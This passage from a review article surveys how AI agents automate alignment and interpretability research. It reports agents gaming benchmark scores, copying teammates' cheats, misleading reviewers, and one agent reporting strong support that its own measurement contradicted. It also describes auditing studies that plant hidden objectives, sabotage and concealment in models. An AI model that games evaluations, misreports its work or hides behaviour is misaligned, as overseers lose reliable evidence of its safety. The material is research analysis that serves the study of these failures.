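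headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the headroom, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is only 34%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero, so an agent could not do well by improving results on only the easiest one.

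Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. They had kept one back for each failure, such as a different set of text-adventure games for power seeking. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on these hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

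They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to bring out bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is the safest. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

In three-turn audits, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. The audited method, from near the top of the same leaderboard, lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to 1. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, lowering it to 5.4. Beyond the middle of the leaderboard, then, higher scores on the deception benchmarks made little difference in the audit.

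The methods also had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but a method failed the instruction-following check only if the score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points or more. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

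In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an alignment score covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive for so little data, but the agent was optimising for the audit that produced the score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The unfinished model had also received some alignment training before the agent began.

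### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose training methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

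The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result, while the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents could beat the human ideas with any method that worked at all. Many researchers' first attempts would presumably fail such a test, and the researchers would then fix those attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison between the agents and the people isn't direct.

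Picking the best of about 150 scores also exaggerates the agents' lead. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score would typically be more than 10 points above the true value. The human side had about four ideas per failure, and the researchers trained each one three times, so luck could raise its best score much less. The audits don't have this bias, because nobody used them to pick the winning method.

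On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were surprisingly similar. Both used the model's own honest answers as training examples, to teach it to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so the model had to learn to correct only the false ones. In this case, the agents' advantage seems to have come from refining the idea over many experiments, which the person had no chance to do.

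The cost favours the agents. Each used about $4 of model time an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, one human idea could cost $1,200.

### How broad the claims are

The two published versions of the study make slightly different claims. In the blog version's title, Anthropic claims that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers already know how to measure. The blog also describes the benchmarks as objective judges that replace fallible people, while the paper refers only to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The paper's wording is better, because people chose the benchmarks and could have chosen badly. Chen and colleagues do not extend their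 claims to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

No other group appears to have published a replication of either study, although Anthropic has released code for both. The closest independent work is *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, which automated the search for ways to train four models to be safer. In each round, three automated methods attacked the model, and an AI agent helped choose how to train it on the attacks that had succeeded. The system kept the new model only if it was safer and had not become much worse at following instructions or helping with harmless requests.

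The main test was a type of multi-message attack that the system had not trained on. The attack succeeded 86% of the time on average before the training and 31% afterwards. One of the four models, Ministral, lost about five points on a test of graduate-level science questions. The drop in successful attacks supports Anthropic's finding that automated searches can make models safer in ways that carry over to new tests. It is weaker evidence of agents' ability to do research, since people had fixed the attack methods, the three training methods and the search procedure. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so much of the improvement probably came from the procedure.

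Agents can also do the more general training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours on Qwen3-4B-Base, the strong model from Anthropic's first study. On six tasks, its average score went up from 15.9 to 67.3. On a matching set of held-out tasks, the average started at 9.2 and reached 48.2. Both results were about the same as those of the assistant released by the model's developer. The agents combined known methods, as Chen and colleagues' agents usually did.

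### What people decided in advance

People did a good deal of the research before Anthropic's agents started.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Study of ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Train a strong model using a weak model's labels | Reduce one named failure in a small model |
| Data | Three sets of labelled examples, which the researchers searched for accidental clues | Public benchmarks, which the researchers checked by hand; the agents built their own training data |
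| Score | Performance gap recovered | Geometric mean of headroom closed |
| Rules | No access to the correct labels | No benchmark data, no copying from stronger models, about 30 minutes of training |

The choice of score made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. The agents had improved the score as asked, but a person who looked only at that score would have thought the problem mostly solved.

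The researchers also had to anticipate that refusing more requests is an easy way for a model to look safe, and they made a rule against models that refuse more harmless requests than before. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, twelve agents worked together on ten failures. Their highest-scoring attempt got 48 on a combined measure of improvement but broke this rule. The best attempt that passed all the checks scored 22. Of the 73 attempts that failed a check, 69 broke this rule.

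Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this too in an experiment at Meta, reported in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They asked an agent to build difficult but fair benchmarks for other research agents, then tested the benchmarks on Claude Opus 5. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

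| Help from people | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to test | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence on what to test | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

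Without help, the agent built a benchmark that was nearly useless for telling strong models apart, and its attempts failed validity checks more often. The experiment was small, with ten problems per benchmark and a single run without help. The detailed condition also included hand-picked sources as well as advice. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve. For now, the pattern fits Anthropic's studies, where people designed the evaluations and agents did most of the rest.

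### Why directions helped once and human ideas did not

Anthropic's two studies seem to give conflicting evidence on whether agents need people to give them research directions. In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Another team of nine got no directions, and its agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their final PGR was almost triple the human baseline of 0.23, so a little under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the team with directions. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

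In the second study, Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers then gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks, and repeated this with seven teams. That did not help either.

The variety of the agents' ideas was measured in bits. With eight families of methods, using all equally often gives 3 bits, and using only one gives 0. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, teams of every kind were near 0.4 bits, about the same as if 92% of the methods belonged to one family and the rest to another.

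Both findings can hold because a vague direction gives an agent a whole area to explore, where it can drop whatever fails, while a specific idea gives it only one place to start. Chen and colleagues allowed their agents to abandon that idea after a fair trial. The weak-to-strong study contains some evidence for this difference. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse than with vague directions, because many ideas that sounded good did not work.

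The agents in the second study that weren't given a human idea still had human ideas to draw on, since they had the survey of published methods. In a single comparison on sycophancy, with internet access switched off, agents closed 29% of the headroom with the survey and 21% without it. This suggests that the survey helped, though repeated runs varied by more than the difference between those two results. A researcher's proposal may have added little to what was already in the survey.

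Converging on similar methods probably also did less harm in the sycophancy study than in the weak-to-strong study. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known paper. If the literature already contains a good approach, agents lose little by all choosing it. In the weak-to-strong study, most of the known methods scored only around 0.2, so agents that stayed close to them risked missing much larger improvements. Nobody has tested these explanations directly. One way to test them would be to repeat the second study with vague directions in place of specific ideas.

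Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they scored. When they accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, the resulting method did much better in the audits than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so trying unusual ideas seems to help only sometimes.

Research outside alignment suggests that agents do get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same Microsoft research agent eight times on one programming task, and its best scores ranged from 68 to 100. Each run tended to keep refining the kind of solution it had settled on early. The researchers then paused the agent at intervals, started four copies with the same files but no memory of the conversation, and after a while continued with the copy that was doing best. Over 13 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.78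 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same computing budget. Taking the best of four separate runs gave an average of only 0.54.

Narrow searches can also produce gains that aren't real. In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents spent 500 rounds improving the training or prompting of small language models. They kept editing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the improvement on the score they were using was 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on independent tests. The two trends happened together, which does not prove that one caused the other. A research team that checks only whether the code keeps changing could miss both.

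### Agents that game the score

Agents in the weak-to-strong study often found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the answers, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Others repeated an experiment until chance produced a good score, or used the scoring server's responses to work out correct answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one method, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low. Unlike EURISKO's self-crediting rule, these agents could not edit the records that determined their score, but they could still exploit the information the score gave them.

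According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They also reserved the mathematics and coding tasks for testing, rather than for developing methods, because those tasks had proved especially easy to game.

The second study had stronger protection against cheating. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and the hidden test data were in an account that the agents had no permission to read. An AI monitor later checked the records of all 1,601 methods, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which it had confirmed cheating. In two thirds of these, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they had imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or misled the reviewer about what a method did. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a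 reported result.

The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor recognised. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

Both studies let agents read one another's work, which may be another way cheating develops. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The agents were told not to cheat to pass it, and could report the fault instead.

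In the first experiment, 7% of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams that could see a record of their members' earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them in the record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it came before anyone had accepted the cheat, but once the record showed an accepted cheat, 82% cheated despite the warning.

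Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each network to cheat. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

These percentages may not apply directly to alignment research, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Not all Claude models are immune, though. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

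Isolating the agents would prevent this kind of copying, but it might slow the research. When Chen and colleagues took away the shared forum in one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the headroom instead of 23%. A more practical response might be to delete rejected work from the forum instead of marking it as rejected. Starting agents afresh for each new problem may help too. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues' agents already started each experiment in a new session with a file of notes, but they could still get each other's code through the forum.

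## AI agents that study the inside of neural networks

The agents in Anthropic's two studies changed a model's training and then measured its behaviour. Other agents do interpretability research on models that are already trained. These agents receive a model, tools for reading and altering its activations, and a question. They propose an answer, test it, revise it and eventually return a description in words, usually with the main evidence for it.

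Researchers can ask an agent a narrow question, such as what one component does, or a very open one. *You and your research agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company gave an early version of its agent a genomics model and asked it to find anything interesting that related to known biological concepts. Nobody has a list of right answers for a real network, so researchers have had to find other ways to judge these agents.

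### One investigation step by step

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study learned features instead, which they get from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *h* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, each *d* is one feature's direction, and each *z* is how active that feature is. For any given word, nearly all the *z*s are zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

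In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and asked them to find the single feature that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text. Agents could write their own texts and use a tool that returned either the most active features for those texts or the activations of any features they named.

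Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, started with a short Portuguese passage about a trip to the market. It dropped one candidate feature for also responding strongly to English and Spanish versions of the passage, and another for responding to Catalan. It settled on feature 41424. The table gives that feature's activation on Kimi K3's texts and on two texts that other agents wrote for the same task.

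| Text | Agent | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, about a trip to the market | Kimi K3 | 26.33 |
| The same in Spanish | Kimi K3 | 1.80 |
| The same in Catalan | Kimi K3 | 0.71 |
| The same in English | Kimi K3 | 0.00 |
| English, about Portugal's beaches, wine and history | Kimi K3 | 0.00 |
| English, about the Portuguese language | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.67 |
| French, about Brazil | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.58 |

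The benchmark then tested the feature by adding its direction, *d*, to Gemma's activations, *h*, while Gemma was writing. This replaced *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. Gemma normally answers in English when asked to introduce itself in two sentences, but with the addition its answer began "Olá! Eu sou o Gemma". Tan and colleagues also tried a random direction of the same length, to check that the change in language wasn't just the result of a disturbance of that size.

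The benchmark's builders had also chosen feature 41424 as their reference answer, so Kimi K3 got exactly the same score as they did. But "responds to Portuguese text" is not quite correct, because the last two texts in the table contain no Portuguese passage and activated the feature more strongly than Kimi K3's did. Kimi K3 sensibly tried an English text about Portugal, but the one it wrote happened not to activate the feature. The benchmark's own 20 test texts did not reveal the exception either, and the feature got a perfect score on them for telling Portuguese from everything else.

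### From describing neurons to designing experiments

These agents grew out of simpler programs. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model describe what the texts that activated a neuron had in common. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. People had designed the procedure, and the language model only filled in the description.

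In the same year, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search for circuits. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a particular task. These components include attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Their program, ACDC, goes through the network's connections and removes those it can alter without changing the output much. Khan, Kohli and colleagues point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) that such programs find the components that matter but leave people to work out what each one does.

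MAIA, from 2024, let the language model choose the experiments as well. It studied networks that process images. *AnyBottle* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a recent version. They tell the agent it can fetch the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs, for example, the agent can take a picture of a dog on grass and remove only the dog. After at most 25 rounds, it has to return a description and a short label. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that could also reuse results from its earlier experiments.

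*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar agent for studying circuits in language models. The agent receives 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, which it studies one at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can check which words an attention head draws on, or which next word the model ranks highest partway through its layers. It can also replace a component's output with the output from a different prompt (activation patching). On average it needed 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component.

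This freedom did not clearly improve the answers. When Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked for a description in a single response, its descriptions matched the published accounts about as well as the agent's did. The comparison may undervalue the agent, because it measures only agreement with those accounts and not whether an explanation was tested on new prompts.

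### Searching for behaviours that researchers planted

Auditing agents look for problems that nobody has pointed out to them. To test them, researchers plant a problem in a model, train the model to hide it, and see whether an agent can find it. A human auditor can take each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can start any number of agents from the same state.

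Three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective in an early game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an investigator agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from trying more often, although the combined system still had to recognise the right answer. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, which makes both figures less representative.

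Anthropic's other two agents studied only how models behaved. One built tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected.

We can't learn much about which tools are useful from a single game, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models to audit. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either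 a weaker or a stronger method. They report that the stronger method cut the rate of confession from about 51% to about 2% of test prompts in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models trained on conversations.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it named up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

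| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a text outside the chat format, with another AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, the conversation-based auditing tool | 30.9% |
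| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Ten guesses is generous, since a fixed list that happened to include five of the 14 behaviours would score 36% without any investigation. But the agent's successes don't look like they came from such a list. Using only chat, it identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare, which isn't an obvious guess, in 60 of 64 runs. It identified deference to users who are wrong, a very common failing, in only 17 of 64.

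None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse using these tools than using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when it had the model continue texts instead.

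The best tool's advantage may be partly an artefact of how Sheshadri and colleagues made the models. A model that has just been trained on thousands of documents about its own bad behaviour may well produce another such document when asked to continue a text. If a problem arose by accident in ordinary training, the model would have no such documents to imitate. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

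The agent also used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could write its own prompts for the model to continue, it never did so. One model secretly hard-coded the answers to programming tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the format of programming problems, but agents that saw this kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have followed the clue.

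*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the agent's ability is only part of the explanation. The study examined odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. A program looked for surprises among 30 responses to each prompt, then made 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to see what changed the behaviour. In one case, a model wrote faulty code for generating random numbers, apparently because the parameters had misleading names.

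They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also look at the model's activations up to five times, through either a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None predicted better than the version that just read the conversation. The tools' output often mentioned both the supposed cause and the behaviour, but these were usually already visible in the conversation, and the output almost never indicated that one had led to the other. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) accordingly treats getting clear gains from such tools as an open problem.

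Auditing agents can still be useful without those gains. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two normal models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### Features that a random network has too

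People set the units of analysis in all the studies that looked inside a model, just as Lenat supplied the only concepts AM could build on. An agent that must pick one feature from a dictionary will return one even if the model spreads the concept over many features or doesn't represent it at all. An agent given a finished circuit can't discover that a component is missing from it.

The features might also tell us less about the model than they seem to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were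 the ones that activated the feature.

In the larger models, descriptions of features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores were close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model random noise in place of each word, so the test did not simply pass everything.

One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. The word "Tuesday" produces much the same pattern each time it enters the network, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. The description "responds to the word Tuesday" is accurate, but it describes the text more than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, at every depth. In trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Sparse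 autoencoders therefore seem to find learned structure, but the usual score doesn't distinguish it from structure that random networks also have. An agent could routinely run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights as a control.

An agent that optimizes a score can also inherit the score's faults. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, built an agent to improve on Delphi, a widely used program that describes each feature in a single pass. They had judged 19 of 50 Delphi descriptions inadequate. In seven of the 19, Delphi had described the texts that activated the feature, although the feature's main role seemed to be influencing the next word. The agent could properly test such cases by altering the feature and observing what the model wrote, but it rarely did so because the results did not raise its score. In one run, it rephrased a description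 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement.

The agent averaged 81.6%, slightly below Delphi's 83.8% and well above the human experts' 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on one of the tests, while a person's description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human descriptions were better and the scorer couldn't apply the qualifications in them. Their judgment isn't independent, because they set the standard for a good description, but the example supports it. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so describing all of the roughly 16,000 features in their dictionary would cost about $6,400 to $28,000, for a single layer of a small model.

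### Published circuits as an answer key

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The best known of these completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, tends to continue with "Mary", and researchers have published an account of the attention heads responsible. A second language model judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

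Some mismatches were arguably due to errors in the published account. In another model that performs this task, researchers had described one head as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published description.

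The agent might also have remembered the answers. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the heads in the GPT-2 circuit by number and explained what they do, without running any experiments. During the investigation, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. Its answers were also imperfect, so a reader looking for signs of copying could easily have missed them. This is the same problem as leakage in a backtest, but it is harder to avoid because researchers have explained few circuits in detail.

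Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results with the real ones to test how much the agent relied on its experiments. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, perhaps because it was drawing on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which an agent repeating the work on this circuit reported strong support for its conclusion although its own measure of the circuit's performance was −4.2%. The paper suggests that the agent may have remembered the expected result.

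One way to avoid both problems is to build networks whose workings people know in advance. Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Other researchers had made them by translating short programs into transformers and retraining them to look more natural. The original programs show the role of each of the 163 components, and the agent has no published explanation to recall.

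Their agent had to sort components into five types and work out each network's task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at sorting, with 79% correct, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common type. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the tasks, with 83% correct. The agent did worse when it had to describe a component's role in its own words, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1. These networks are much smaller and tidier than real language models, so the figures are probably more useful for comparing agents than for predicting their accuracy on a real model.

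Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test whether an agent has grouped the right attention heads together without needing a known correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping for the GPT-2 circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

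### When a description fails under intervention

One of Khan and colleagues' networks takes a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a, it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Suppose an agent proposes that a certain component marks whether each letter is an "x". It can test this by replacing the component's activity for "c" with its activity for an "x". If the proposal is right, the network should now give 1, 1, 2/3, as it would for x, x, a. Swapping the activity of a component that merely happened to respond differently to "x" than to other letters would be unlikely to produce exactly those numbers.

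Agents don't always run such tests. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, 31 of the networks without telling it how to proceed. It intervened in only 15. It relied on observation for 12, and for the other 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified the tasks as often as the researchers' own agent, which used the same language model but had to follow a fixed cycle of observing, proposing and testing. A score based only on the final answer would therefore not show that 16 of the 31 explanations lacked causal evidence.

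Requiring tests seems to help. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step from their own agent, its accuracy fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a model that plans good tests can still have trouble carrying them out. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, yet only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

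Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in a real model, Llama 3 8B. Human judges rated 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 10 descriptions correct, but only 1 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini often inferred that a component helped to produce the right answer because the answer could be read from the component's activity. Researchers found that altering some of those components had little effect.

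The ten agents in Tan and colleagues' benchmark showed a similar gap across 20 tasks. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that responded only to the right texts, close to the 98.9 for features people chose. The best agent scored 31.5 for choosing features that made the model write about the concept or in the right language, while the human choices scored 57.8. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that responded more strongly to the English control (4.50) than to the Portuguese text (3.81), and adding it did not change the model's language.

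The comparison somewhat favours the human choices, because the benchmark's builders had checked most of them against the same texts they later used for scoring. Even so, the human choices were not always better. For property listings, the human choice scored 39 for its effect on the model's writing, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. But those two features also made 32.5% and 52.5% of the model's answers incoherent. Pushing a model hard enough to change what it writes about can also damage the rest of its answer, so researchers need to check more than an intervention's intended effect.

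### Claims that interventions can and cannot test

These are problems with how agents and researchers use interventions. Both can run many more interventions than most laboratory scientists can. Adam needed up to five days to record a growth curve, and no two yeast cultures are identical. In a neural network, an agent can change one activation, leave everything else as it was and run the model again. It can also undo the change or repeat the experiment from the same state. *AuditBench*'s design called for more than 11,600 investigations, which is more than human auditors could carry out.

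Some claims about a network are easy to test. An agent can show that a feature responds to one set of texts and not another, that replacing an attention head's output on certain prompts makes "Mary" less likely by a measured amount, or that renaming a parameter removes an error. Another researcher who doubts the result can repeat the experiment on the same weights.

Refuting a description of a feature is easier than establishing one. In a task about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded to a sentence about a pet cat, but also to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". It rejected the feature, concluding that the feature detected the letters "cat". Kimi K3 had rejected the same feature as a candidate for Portuguese, after it responded strongly to an English passage about a market that doesn't contain those letters. Claude Opus 5 was therefore right that the feature didn't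 represent cats, but its own explanation was at best incomplete. No number of examples can rule out another exception, although an agent can look for exceptions much faster than a person.

Showing that a component plays no part is also difficult. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing because the other takes over, much as duplicate genes in yeast masked one another's effects in Adam's experiments. An agent would have to remove both heads together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs. For the same reason, an audit that finds no hidden behaviour is weaker evidence than one that finds some, especially when the model's developers don't know what kind of behaviour to look for.

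Claims about what a model believed or intended are even harder to test. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring mainly because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought otherwise. To test that, an agent would have to change the supposed belief and nothing else, then see whether the model still bypassed its permissions. The agent can change the activations however it likes, but it has to know which change would alter only that belief. Anthropic regularly uses interpretability tools when it assesses new models, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as suggestive evidence only.

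## Whether alignment research can be checked as earlier successes were

The prospects for automating alignment research depend on the task. An agent can quickly find out whether a feature responds to Portuguese, for example, but not whether a model had good intentions. Lenat also found that results varied by subject. By 1983 he had tried his program EURISKO on eight subjects, and he drew up a list of what makes a subject suitable for automated discovery. Although he did not have alignment in mind, his list can be applied to individual alignment tasks.

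### Lenat's conditions

Lenat looked for a subject with these features:

1. It is little explored. In an old subject, people have already found most of the easy results, and the standard notation may give others away.
2. The program can carry out experiments or simulate them.
3. There are too many candidates for a person to search by hand, but good ones are not so rare that heuristics can't find them.
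4. It is rich in heuristics, with many kinds of objects and operations and no algorithm that makes rules of thumb unnecessary.
5. There are ways to generate candidates, to discard bad ones early and to evaluate the rest.
6. The language in which the program writes its candidates suits the subject.

Chip design was a problem of about the right size for EURISKO, since one in every 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. Lenat remarked that nobody would need a program if the rate were one in five, and that no program of the 1980s could have searched enough candidates if it were one in a billion.

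The table applies the conditions to three alignment tasks.

| Condition | Reducing a measured failure | Explaining a circuit | Judging whether a more capable model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
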